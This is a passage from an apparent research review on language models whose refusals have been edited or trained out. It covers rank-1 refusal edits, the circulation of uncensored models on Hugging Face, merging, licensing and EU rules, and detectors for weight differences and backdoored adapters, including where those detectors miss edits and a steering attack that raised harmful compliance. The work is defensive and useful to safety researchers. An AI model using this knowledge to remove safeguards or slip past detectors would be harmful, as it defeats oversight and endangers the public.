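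An edit that targets only refusal can be far more compact. A change to a matrix has rank 1 if it affects the layer's output along only one direction, as the safety injection by Abu Shairah and colleagues does, because every column of the change is then a multiple of that direction. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* ("abliteration" is a nickname for editing refusals out of the weights), Hurtado (2026) measured E₁, the energy in the strongest direction, averaged over matrices in the middle layers. E₁ was 1.0 for the difference between an uncensored Qwen3 model and the aligned model it came from.

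When Hurtado subtracted the base model instead, so that the difference also included all the post-training, E₁ was still 0.77. If the post-training was spread thinly over many directions, the refusal edit was about three times as large, in squared size, as everything else that changed in those matrices. So a difference that takes little space to store can still be a large change to the weights. At rank 1, the edit to 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 takes about 1 MB, and truncation loses nothing. Retraining a model until it complies may not produce a rank-1 difference, and an adapter made from the retrained model's difference could lose some of the behaviour, as the truncated chat difference did.

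## How safety-removed models circulate on Hugging Face

People who share uncensored models on Hugging Face mostly seem to upload complete checkpoints, which other users then compress and upload again. An edit that removes only refusals can fit in about a megabyte, so someone could publish just the edit for others to add to the original model.

### Counting uncensored models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used 55 search terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories (online folders where users publish models or datasets). A language model sorted the candidates into categories and rejected 30% as false matches, leaving 12,360.

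| Category | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 | 28.1% |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | 66.1% |
| Merges | 547 | 4.4% |
| Malicious datasets | 178 | 1.4% |

In this count, an original is a model whose maker deliberately changed its safety behaviour, by any method. A compressed copy stores the same model with fewer bits per weight so that it runs on an ordinary computer.

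Mostly different accounts make and copy uncensored models. At least 1,055 accounts published originals and at least 1,011 published copies, but only 24% of the makers did both. Most makers (61%) published a single model. Copying is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of all copies. Uncensored models made up 80% of one account's uploads and 74% of another's, but only 6% of the third's, which total more than 26,000. The third account seems to copy uncensored models mainly because it copies almost everything.

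Makers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once a new tool had automated much of the work. By 10a Labs' percentages, about 30% of the repositories are based on Meta's Llama family and about 30% on Alibaba's Qwen family. This concentration should give any one weight difference more models it could be applied to, though it won't suit every size and release in a family.

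These numbers are rough. A single language model sorted the repositories in one pass, and no human checked a sample of its decisions. 10a Labs didn't measure how many repositories it wrongly labelled uncensored or how many uncensored models the search missed. It counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, and it didn't look at private repositories or other hosting sites. It also reports no tests of whether the models refuse. It cites another count, of 8,608 uncensored models, in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so some models with that label still refuse fairly often.

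### Why the copies outlast the original

A compressed copy contains all of the model's weights, so it runs without the original. If Hugging Face or the maker deletes the original, the copies still work. They are stored in several file formats under other people's accounts, some of them on sites that Hugging Face doesn't control.

Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but the copies are unevenly spread. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each, so many other originals must have few copies or none. Deleting an original may well remove the model from public view if it is obscure, but probably won't if it is popular.

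10a Labs suggest that action against the few large copying accounts would reduce supply more than action against the many makers. Since they collected their data, one of the three largest copying accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, about 11% of the total. They don't explain why. They write that its copies persist elsewhere but don't say how many, so we don't know how much the disappearance reduced supply. Anyone who still has an original can also compress it again, so removing the copies alone might only interrupt the supply.

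Something similar happened with image models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, another model-sharing site announced that it would ban models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment processors. Users took advantage of the advance notice to organise an effort to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face.

### Nobody has counted the differences

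The census has no category for files that hold only a weight difference and not a working model. The search might have missed such files, or the language model might have classified them as originals or false matches. 10a Labs mention adapters as one way to uncensor a model, but don't count them separately either. For 21% of the originals, the repository's description didn't indicate the method.

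*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found over 11,000 uncensored models by mapping the links between models and datasets, then training a classifier on a small set of labelled examples. The links it describes include fine-tuning, merging, compression and the use of harmful datasets, but not subtraction, so its count doesn't show how many models were made that way.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. An uploader can label a model as a fine-tuned version, a compressed version, an adapter or a merge of another model, but there is no label for a weight difference, so difference files would be hard to find even with the full records. Descriptions also tend to get shorter the further a model is from its source. A derived model's description is on average about half as long as its parent's,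 and about 30% of derived models have descriptions that include software-generated text.

Adapters have a label on Hugging Face, so someone could count the ones that remove refusals, but nobody seems to have published such a count. Without one, we can't say what share of uncensored releases are adapters, weight differences or full checkpoints.

Weight differences may rarely be shared on their own, because a full difference is as large as the model it changes but can't run by itself. Most people who use uncensored models seem to want something easier. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. The instructions for 43% of them mention a service that installs ready-compressed models with one command, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, when that service was maturing, several months before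 the surge in new uncensored models.

Even if difference files are rare, anyone can calculate a difference by subtracting the weights of a public parent model from those of its uncensored version. A compressed copy is a worse source, because the rounding errors from compression may be as large as the changes that removed the refusals.

### Merging with an uncensored model

Merges use weight differences even when nobody calculates one. Suppose a user averages two models that descend from the same aligned model. One is an uncensored copy, which differs from the aligned model by the safety-removing difference δ. The other is good at some task and differs by τ. Their average is

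½(θ_aligned + δ) + ½(θ_aligned + τ) = θ_aligned + ½δ + ½τ

In the two-weight example from the first section, the uncensored copy has the weights (0.30, 0.10) and the medical sibling has (0.55, −0.25). Their average is (0.425, −0.075), which is the aligned model plus half of each difference. Someone who averages them may only want to combine two capable models, but the result also includes half of the safety-removing difference. 10a Labs says that people merge uncensored models with others to improve abilities such as reasoning.

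Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by two researchers at Tencent, give a bound on how bad such an average can be. If ℒ is the loss, a measure of a model's errors, then

ℒ(θ_avg) − ½(ℒ(θ₁) + ℒ(θ₂)) ≤ (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are close together, so the right-hand side is small and the merge is at worst slightly worse than the average of its two sources. That is reassuring when both sources are good at something. But suppose that ℒ measures failures to refuse, and that it is 0.1 for the aligned source and 3.0 for the uncensored one. The bound then allows the merge a loss of about 1.55. The merge could do much better than that, since the bound is only an upper limit, but nothing in it protects the refusals.

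Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several popular merging methods and found that they pass on misalignment as well as expertise. Their remedy is for methods that use sample data to decide how to combine the models. If the sample contains only medical questions, for example, nothing in it favours a combination that refuses harmful requests. They therefore generate examples of safe behaviour as well as examples from the specialist subject, and use both to optimise the merge, treating alignment as another skill to preserve. This presumably requires at least one source model that is still aligned, since merging can only combine what the source models have learned.

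### Merging models that are all aligned

Merged models usually refuse harmful requests when all their source models do, at least when people ask directly. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models, including two sizes of Llama 2, on five ordinary tasks such as coding and school mathematics, with a separate fine-tune for each task. They then merged the results in pairs by adding their task vectors. The merges from all six chat models had an attack success rate of 0.0% on plain harmful requests, as judged by an automatic classifier. This fits the arithmetic, because sources that still refuse have no safety-removing difference to pass on.

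The result depends on fine-tuning that left the refusals in place. Zhe and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models stayed aligned, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2 on similar material made it considerably less safe. Merging two models that had each lost some safety this way could produce a less safe model, even if nobody had tried to uncensor either one. Zhe and colleagues also found that jailbreaks designed for merged models worked much better on the merges than on their sources, so a merge can behave unsafely where its sources did not.

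### Mixing the base model back in

A merge can also lose safety when one of its sources is the base model. People have good reasons to make such merges. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that post-training makes models overconfident. On a hard test of general knowledge, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for the aligned version. Mixing 60% base and 40% aligned weights cut the gap to 0.22 and raised accuracy from the aligned model's 39.8% to 44.3%.

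They then tested how such mixtures affect safety. The safety score in the table comes from ToxiGen, a toxicity test where higher is better. The hazardous knowledge score comes from questions on dangerous subjects, and the last score in each group measures how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Share of aligned weights | Gemma 3 12B: safety / hazardous knowledge / instructions | Qwen2.5 7B: safety / hazardous knowledge / instructions |
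|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 / 56.2 / 19.4 | 60.3 / 60.8 / 29.4 |
| 50% | 43.3 / 58.8 / 47.5 | 58.5 / 62.1 / 51.4 |
| 70% | 54.6 / 58.5 / 55.5 | 58.3 / 62.5 / 55.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 / 58.3 / 76.2 | 58.1 / 62.1 / 56.8 |
| 100% (aligned model) | 86.4 / 56.4 / 77.1 | 82.8 / 58.4 / 71.4 |

Hazardous knowledge hardly changes, which suggests that post-training mostly changes what a model is willing to write, not what it knows. Safety changes a lot. Replacing a tenth of Gemma's aligned weights with base weights removed about two thirds of the safety gained in post-training, but almost none of the ability to follow instructions. For Qwen, the same replacement removed the whole safety gain.

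Gemma's safety score stays flat over the first half of the range, then jumps by 28 points in the last tenth. A change in the weights could cause this odd pattern, but so could the test, for example if its prompt format suits only the fully aligned model. The experiment is a reason to be cautious about mixing in base weights, but it doesn't show how many refusals the mixtures lost, because ToxiGen doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

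Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that the mixtures add no new risk, because the base model is already public and a mixture is at least as safe as the base. Their results don't quite support the second claim, since every Qwen mixture has a lower safety score than the Qwen base model. The larger problem is that a base model is a poor assistant, so a mixture that follows instructions nearly as well as the aligned model, but with much weaker safety, could be more useful to someone with harmful aims than either original model.

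Adding more than 100% of the chat vector doesn't make the model safer either. The instruction-following score fell from 75.4% at a coefficient of 1.1 to 10.3% at 2.0. Cao and colleagues had found that Llama 3.1 changed little at coefficients up to 1.5, so the usable range seems to depend on the model.

Merging can also restore safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a fine-tuned model with its version from before fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the new task. Users often cannot tell from a merged model's description whether merging made it more or less safe.

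### Licences

Someone who publishes a weight difference has usually downloaded two models and accepted the licence of each. These licences vary widely in what they allow. According to Laufer and colleagues, over 60% of the Hugging Face models that record a licence use a permissive one, such as the MIT licence, which lets people modify, merge and redistribute the material. A developer who released a model on such terms has little ground to object to a difference made from it.

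Other licences restrict what people do with modified versions. Laufer and colleagues quote the terms for Google's Gemma, which require anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement and forbid some uses, including sexually explicit chatbots. Many uploaders drop such terms. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models and found that about 15% had different licences, with the derived model's usually more permissive. When models derived from Gemma changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers care more about openness than about the risk of legal action. They relied on the licences that uploaders recorded, so some of the changes may be mistakes, and they didn't establish how many breach the original terms.

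It is unclear whether a weight difference released without its base model counts as a derivative of that model. LMSYS believed that releasing Vicuna as a difference complied with LLaMA's licence, but that was only its own reading, and a licence that defines derivatives broadly could cover a difference. A base model's developer who wanted a difference removed from Hugging Face would probably have to argue that it infringes their intellectual property, which is what the site's takedown procedure covers.

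### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face also has a content policy. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, captured a version on 22 August 2026 that is dated 10 April 2025 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*, 2026). According to this record, the policy bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". It lets Hugging Face suspend accounts or, as a milder measure, unrank content to make it less prominent. A more general clause lets the company moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances, with consent as "a core value".

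These rules concern what content does, so they fit a weight difference on its own poorly, because the file generates nothing until someone adds it to a model. A model with its refusals removed doesn't clearly break the rule on malicious code either, since it will write many things besides malware. In practice, Hugging Face has tolerated uncensored models on a large scale. The 10a Labs search found thousands of them by their names and descriptions, so their makers were labeling them openly.

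Hugging Face enforces its rules unevenly, even where the harm is clearer. AI Forensics tested nine image-editing models hosted there and found that seven generated fake nude images without any attempt to get around safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). The findings drew attention from regulators in the EU and the UK. This pressure might lead Hugging Face to enforce its rules more strictly, but before it could act on models with refusals removed, it would have to decide that removing refusals breaks a rule and then find a way to screen uploads for it.

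### The EU's test for modified models

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning those who develop such models and make them available in the EU under their own name, even as a free download. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A weight difference can't generate anything on its own, so it is doubtful that it counts as a model. A complete uncensored checkpoint made from a large chat model could count, which raises the question of whether the person who changed it becomes a provider.

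According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's answer depends on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission assumes that it does if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk.

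Subtraction uses far less compute than this. For a model with 8 billion weights, subtracting one checkpoint from another, scaling the difference and adding it to a third model takes three operations per weight, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ in total. The lower of the two fallback thresholds is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, more than a trillion times as many.

Counting the training that produced the uncensored copy would raise the total but probably not change the outcome. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so Huang and colleagues used about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations to continue pre-training the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese. That is less than 1% of the fallback threshold, and uncensoring a model normally takes far less data.

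The Commission intends the test to exempt nearly everyone who modifies a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. Modifiers who do reach it only have to document the modification and any new training data, not the whole model.

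The threshold works well enough for its main purpose, since a modification that adds a lot of ability usually takes a lot of computing. Removing refusals is an exception, because it takes almost no computing and, as the scores for hazardous knowledge suggest, adds little knowledge, but it changes how a model responds to dangerous requests. One could argue that this is a significant change in systemic risk if the original is among the most advanced models. The Commission leaves some room for this argument, because it judges each case individually and calls computing "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities.

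The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. They describe how the Commission will enforce it, which has included fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission says its approach may change as the technology does. For now, a person who publishes a safety-removing difference is unlikely to have duties as a provider under the AI Act. The guidelines don't cover other EU laws, including those on liability, so someone whose published difference contributed to harm could still face a claim under those laws.

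## Detecting removed refusals from the weights

A hosting site that wanted to act on uncensored models would need a way to find them that doesn't depend on uploaders' descriptions. It could send each model harmful requests and count the refusals, but Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, points out that this is slow, can't cover every kind of harm, and fails if somebody has trained the model to refuse well-known test questions and answer other harmful ones.

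A site can quickly check whether an upload is identical to the developer's release by comparing the files' hashes, which are short strings computed from their contents. Changing any part of a file changes its hash. But a mismatch only shows that something changed, because harmless fine-tunes also have different hashes, and so do compressed copies, the form that most uncensored uploads take.

Some researchers look inside the model for signs that its refusals have been removed. Hurtado measures one sign in the activations and another in the weights, then adds them into a single score.

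### Hurtado's two signals

The auditor needs the suspect model and a trusted reference, meaning an original checkpoint known to be authentic. Both signals compare the two.

The activation gap measures how differently a model represents harmful and harmless requests. Hurtado runs 500 pairs of requests through both models. Each pair has a harmful request and a harmless one on a similar topic that starts with the same verb, so the two differ mainly in harm, not in wording. At each layer ℓ in the middle third of the network, Hurtado averages the last-token activations for the harmful requests (μ_harm) and for the harmless ones (μ_safe). The reference model's averages give a refusal direction r̂ by much the same subtraction that Abu Shairah and colleagues used. For any model M,

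gap(M) = average over ℓ of (μ_harm − μ_safe) · r̂

ρ = gap(suspect) / gap(reference)

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the reference model's harmful average were (3, 1) and its harmless average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so r̂ is (1, 0) and the gap is 2. If the suspect's averages are (1.4, 1.2) and (1.0, 1.1), they differ by (0.4, 0.1). The component along r̂ is 0.4, so ρ is 0.4/2 = 0.2. A model with its refusals intact has a ρ near 1. In two families of models with refusals edited out, Hurtado measured values between 0.04 and 0.24.

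The second signal is E₁, the share of the weight difference's energy in its strongest direction. With σ₁, σ₂ and so on as the singular values of the difference in one matrix,

E₁ = average over matrices of σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Hurtado calculates it for the matrices that the middle layers use to write to the residual stream. It is 1 for a rank-1 refusal edit and usually lower for ordinary fine-tuning.

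To combine the signals, Hurtado puts them on the same scale by subtracting the mean over a set of known models and dividing by the standard deviation, an operation written z. The score is

s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

where the minus sign makes a low activation gap count as suspicious.

Each signal covers a weakness in the other. The activation gap uses one direction per layer, so it can miss an edit that removes refusals along several directions. It also works poorly on models that reason at length before they answer, because the reasoning may determine whether they refuse, and it comes after the token at which Hurtado measures. E₁ stays high in both cases, but it also responds to concentrated changes unrelated to refusal. When Hurtado removed a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction, E₁ was 1.0, yet the model gave no unsafe answers and ρ was about 0.99.

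### How well the score separates models

Hurtado started with a registry of 273 public checkpoints from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model. Hurtado scored only 71 of them, because each model had to be downloaded in full and run on a single workstation. A safety classifier judged that 57 of the 71 gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. The other 14 still refused, and Hurtado excluded them. The comparison group was 37 models with harmless edits: 26 fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, 9 merges and 2 base models that others had taught to follow instructions.

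The main result is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This means the uncensored model scores higher than the harmless one in about 95% of the 2,109 possible pairs between the two groups, which contain 57 and 37 models.

AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but a hosting site would have to choose one. Hurtado left out each family in turn and tested whether a cut-off chosen on the others worked on it. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of uncensored models that the test flags and the share of harmless ones that it passes.

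| Signal | AUROC | Uncensored models flagged, unseen family | False alarms, unseen family | Balanced accuracy, unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| E₁ | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |

Adding the signals helps more on unseen families than on familiar ones, but the ranges are wide because there are so few models. The 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from 3% to 22%.

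With one cut-off for all families, the score flagged 53 of the 57 uncensored models and wrongly flagged two of the nine merges and three of the 26 ordinary fine-tunes. The four uncensored models it missed were ordinary cases of edited-out refusals, not the multi-directional or reasoning models on which the activation gap fails.

A false-alarm rate of 11% would be a serious problem on a large site. If 1% of uploads were uncensored, the test would flag 90 of the 100 uncensored models in every 10,000 uploads, along with about 1,090 harmless ones, so only about one flag in thirteen would be correct. Hurtado proposes using the score to decide which models a person should look at, without rejecting any automatically.

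The labels also come from software, but they seem fairly reliable. A second classifier, made by a different company, matched the labels for 55 of the 59 models whose answers Hurtado had saved. Some disagreement was likely because the second classifier checked for harmful answers, while the first was chosen to detect refusals.

### The work behind the two signals

E₁ comes from Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), who argue in *Watch the Weights* that the strongest directions of a weight difference correspond to behaviours that fine-tuning added. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keep the 20 strongest output directions of the difference in each of two matrices per layer. Then they run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They flag any later prompt whose similarity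 falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor runs. After n ordinary prompts, the chance that the latest one set a given record is 1/n. The monitor keeps a record high and a record low for each of t directions, so the chance of a false alarm on that prompt is at most about 2t/n.

The monitor was tested on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular word or phrase switches on. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the triggered responses, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words were common in the conversations used to set the monitor's normal range.

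Zhong and Raghunathan also had a language model describe what each direction responds to in three chat models. The descriptions mention refusal for 5.5% of the directions in Llama 3.1 8B, 5.4% in Qwen2.5 7B and 1.6% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Refusal training therefore shows up among the strongest directions of a chat vector, along with mathematics, emoji, translation and prompts for an image generator. Attackers can use these directions as well as monitors. Altering activations along them and adding a short prefix to the prompt raised the share of harmful requests answered by one specially hardened model from 9.6% to 82.1%.

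Hurtado uses only how concentrated the weight difference is. Calculating E₁ takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model, but E₁ discards information about what the strongest direction does.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) try to recover that information in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They take the strongest directions of a weight difference and estimate which words each one makes the model more likely to write. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with various planted backdoors, their best method put a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten words in 11 of 12 tests. They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers, and found by comparison that some apparent detections were false. One false detection was a set of refusal words in the weight difference for a model with a backdoor for harmful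 requests. An auditor who finds refusal words in a weight difference therefore can't conclude that somebody has removed the refusals.

The activation gap is a variant of Messenger's scan. Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, uses 16 pairs of requests for each of three concepts, one of which is harmful content. The scan projects the activations onto the line between the two averages and measures how far apart the groups are:

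separation = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless) / pooled standard deviation

A separation above 3.5 counts as a pass and one below 2 as critical. This part needs no reference model. A second, optional part compares the direction between the groups with the same direction in a trusted original model. The suspect fails if the cosine similarity is below 0.8 or its separation differs from the original's by more than 20%. The table shows some of the 14 models tested and the share of 20 harmful requests each one answered, as judged by a phrase-matching program.

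| Model | Separation | Similarity to the original's direction | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 0.69 | – | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 5.67 | – | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals edited out | 3.33 | 0.55 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained to comply | 5.45 | preserved | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B, aligned | 4.66 | – | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, refusals edited out | 4.54 | 0.83 | 100% |

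The scan without a reference misses the last Gemma model, which answered every harmful request but has almost the same separation as the original. The comparison with the original detects it, because the similarity is slightly below 0.8 in most of the layers Messenger measured. Neither part detects the retrained Llama. Messenger suggests, but hasn't verified, that the retraining may have changed only how the model turns its internal state into words.

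The scan agreed with the labels of 10 of the 14 models when each model's thresholds were recalculated from the other 13. Two of the four disagreements were arguably due to wrong labels. One model published as an ordinary aligned Mistral had a separation of 1.39 and answered 95% of the harmful requests, so flagging it was correct. But 16 pairs is a small sample, and when Messenger resampled them, the uncertainty interval included the pass mark for 26 of 42 measurements.

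In Hurtado's tests on unseen model families, Messenger's scan detected 35% of the uncensored models without a reference, with a 6% false alarm rate. With a reference, it detected 42%, with a 20% false alarm rate. The activation gap alone detected 83%, with a 27% false alarm rate. Like most of these studies, Hurtado's compared a new method with someone else's.

Messenger's scan should work on compressed copies of a model, which is an advantage over methods that need exact weights. Compressing Llama 3.1 8B to four bits per weight changed the scan's separation by at most 4.4%. Hurtado's harmless models included no compressed copies, and the rounding errors in such a copy would add many small changes to the weight difference.

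### When the model has other changes

E₁ is a share, so it falls when the suspect differs from the reference in other ways. Suppose that the refusal edit to a matrix has rank 1 and squared size a², and that all the other changes have squared size b² and are spread thinly over many other directions. Then approximately

E₁ = a² / (a² + b²)

This is why E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77 when Hurtado used the base model as the reference, though the audit still flagged the model. E₁ would be 0.5 if the other changes were as large as the edit, and 0.25 if they were three times as large in squared size. A test that used only E₁, with a cut-off of 0.5, would miss the edit in the last case.

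Scaling both differences equally doesn't change E₁. Averaging an uncensored model with a task model halves both differences, so a² and b² both fall to a quarter and their ratio stays the same. E₁ depends on how large the refusal edit was compared with the task training. An edit should be easy to spot when merged with a lightly fine-tuned model, and hard to spot when merged with a model that has had a lot of further pre-training.

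Choosing the right reference can remove the problem. In the two-weight example from the first section, someone added a safety-removing difference of (−0.20, +0.30) to a medical sibling and got (0.35, 0.05). An auditor who subtracts the sibling's weights from this model's recovers exactly (−0.20, +0.30), but one who has only the aligned model gets (−0.15, +0.25), which mixes the removal with the medical training. The best reference is the model's immediate parent, but the parent may be someone's private fine-tune, or the uploader may name the wrong one.

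The activation gap doesn't shrink in this way, because it measures the model's response along one direction rather than a share of the total change. This suggests it matters more for heavily modified models, though Hurtado doesn't report results by amount of modification.

Another approach is to check whether a model's weights have changed more than harmless training would have changed them. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) compares two backdoored Qwen3 models with twins trained by the same recipe without the poisoned examples. The measure is the largest gap between the distributions of a matrix's weights before and after training. This gap was 2.2 times as large for the backdoored 4-billion-parameter model as for its twin, and about 1.5 times as large for the 8-billion-parameter one. This comparison requires knowing how the suspect model was trained, which an outsider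 usually doesn't. It would also be of little help in detecting a refusal edit, which can be very small.

### What each published form exposes

Adapters and separately published weight differences contain only the change, so an inspector can read it directly from the file. In a full checkpoint, the change is mixed in with billions of original weights, and an inspector can isolate it only by subtracting a reference checkpoint.

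| Published form | What an inspector can measure from the file alone | What needs another model |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Size and directions of the change in the matrices it covers | The activation gap, which needs the original model |
| Weight difference | Size and directions of the change in every matrix | The activation gap, which needs the original model |
| Full checkpoint | Separation of harmful and harmless requests | The change itself |
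| Compressed checkpoint | The same separation, slightly altered | The change itself, blurred by rounding |

Zhong and Raghunathan tried to detect backdoors without a reference model, using the strongest directions of the fine-tuned weights themselves. This method detected every backdoor in some models but did little better than chance in others.

An adapter's weight change can be read directly, but the audit still has to be adjusted for adapters. A change of rank r has at most r nonzero singular values, so E₁ is at least 1/r, and a rank-1 adapter always scores 1.0, whatever it was trained to do. Using E₁ on adapters would therefore require comparing each one with harmless adapters of the same rank.

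### Screening adapters from their weights

Most work on screening adapters looks for planted triggers, not removed refusals. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculate five numbers for each of the four attention matrices that an adapter changes in one late layer: the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values, how evenly the singular values are spread, and how many extreme entries the change has. A simple classifier then turns the 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter has a backdoor.

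The researchers calibrated the classifier on 400 harmless adapters and 100 poisoned ones for each of three models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, it then correctly classified all 50 new harmless adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones. But the test was narrow. The new poisoned adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as those used in calibration, and the researchers assumed that the attacker wasn't trying to avoid detection. The test was also small enough that a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would raise no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters about 8% of the time.

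None of this shows that the classifier would detect an adapter that removes refusals. Such an adapter has no trigger and changes the answers to harmful requests all the time, and the classifier has never been given one.

Weight statistics also transfer badly between models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured how unevenly the size of the change varies between matrices. This statistic separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the 7-billion-parameter version its AUROC fell to 0.65, because random differences between training runs affected the weights more than the poisoning did. Even on the smaller model, a cut-off set for adapters of rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. A test that ran the adapters on a fixed set of prompts kept working across model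 sizes and families with the same cut-off.

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) is the closest work to screening for lost refusals. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, some with ordinary training and others with training that rewarded the worse of two answers, either the more harmful or the less helpful one. Adapters trained towards harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, against 11.2% for the ordinary ones. A classifier that used only the weights told all the groups apart without error, but each group had only two to five test adapters.

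Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between ordinary and altered adapters, since the scores clustered near 0 and 1. Within the group trained towards harmful answers, the size of the change correlated almost perfectly with harmful compliance. But size alone couldn't be used to distinguish training towards harm from training towards unhelpfulness.

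The classifier then had an AUROC of 0.00 on adapters that Paul had made by another method, which calculates a change from activations without any training. It rated every one of them as more normal than every adapter it had learned to flag. These calculated changes were close to rank 1, which Hurtado's E₁ scores as most suspicious. The adapters had broken the model, which wrote nonsense, so this isn't a fair test of detecting lost refusals. It does show that a detector trained on one way of changing a model can confidently misclassify changes made another way.

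Image generators give the strongest evidence that an adapter's weights reveal its purpose. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute wanted a way to identify adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material. The method had to work without generating any images, because doing so could itself be illegal. They trained only on harmless stand-ins, such as the apparent age of ordinary synthetic faces. They used the strongest output direction in each layer of an adapter to predict what it had learned to draw, with an AUROC of 0.976 across 957 adapters and seven kinds of subject.

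The direction of the weight change mattered more than its size. In a comparison on the same adapters, the strongest direction reached 0.979, while the size of the change reached only 0.850. Rescaling an adapter did not affect the detection of age, and compressing it to four bits lowered the AUROC only from 0.992 to 0.990. Each base model needed its own detector, and Africa and colleagues didn't test several adapters combined in one model.

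They also found that only 21% of 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting site came with a detailed record of their training. For the rest, the uploader controls what accompanying information the site gets.

For language models, the result suggests that a detector could be trained on the directions of many refusal-removing adapters for one base model, with harmless adapters of the same ranks for comparison, but none of these studies did that. The refusal direction differs between models, so a site would need a detector for each popular base model, though uncensored models are concentrated in a few families.

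### Changes that add safety

A safety vector and its reverse have the same E₁, because changing the sign of every entry in a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged. A rank-1 edit that strengthens refusals, like the one by Abu Shairah and colleagues, therefore scores 1.0, just as a removal does. Hurtado tested this by retraining an uncensored model to refuse again. The retrained model had a refusal rate of 100%, compared with 12% for a control without that training, and its E₁ was 1.0. Some of that signal may come from the earlier removal of its refusals, but the algebra leads to the same conclusion.

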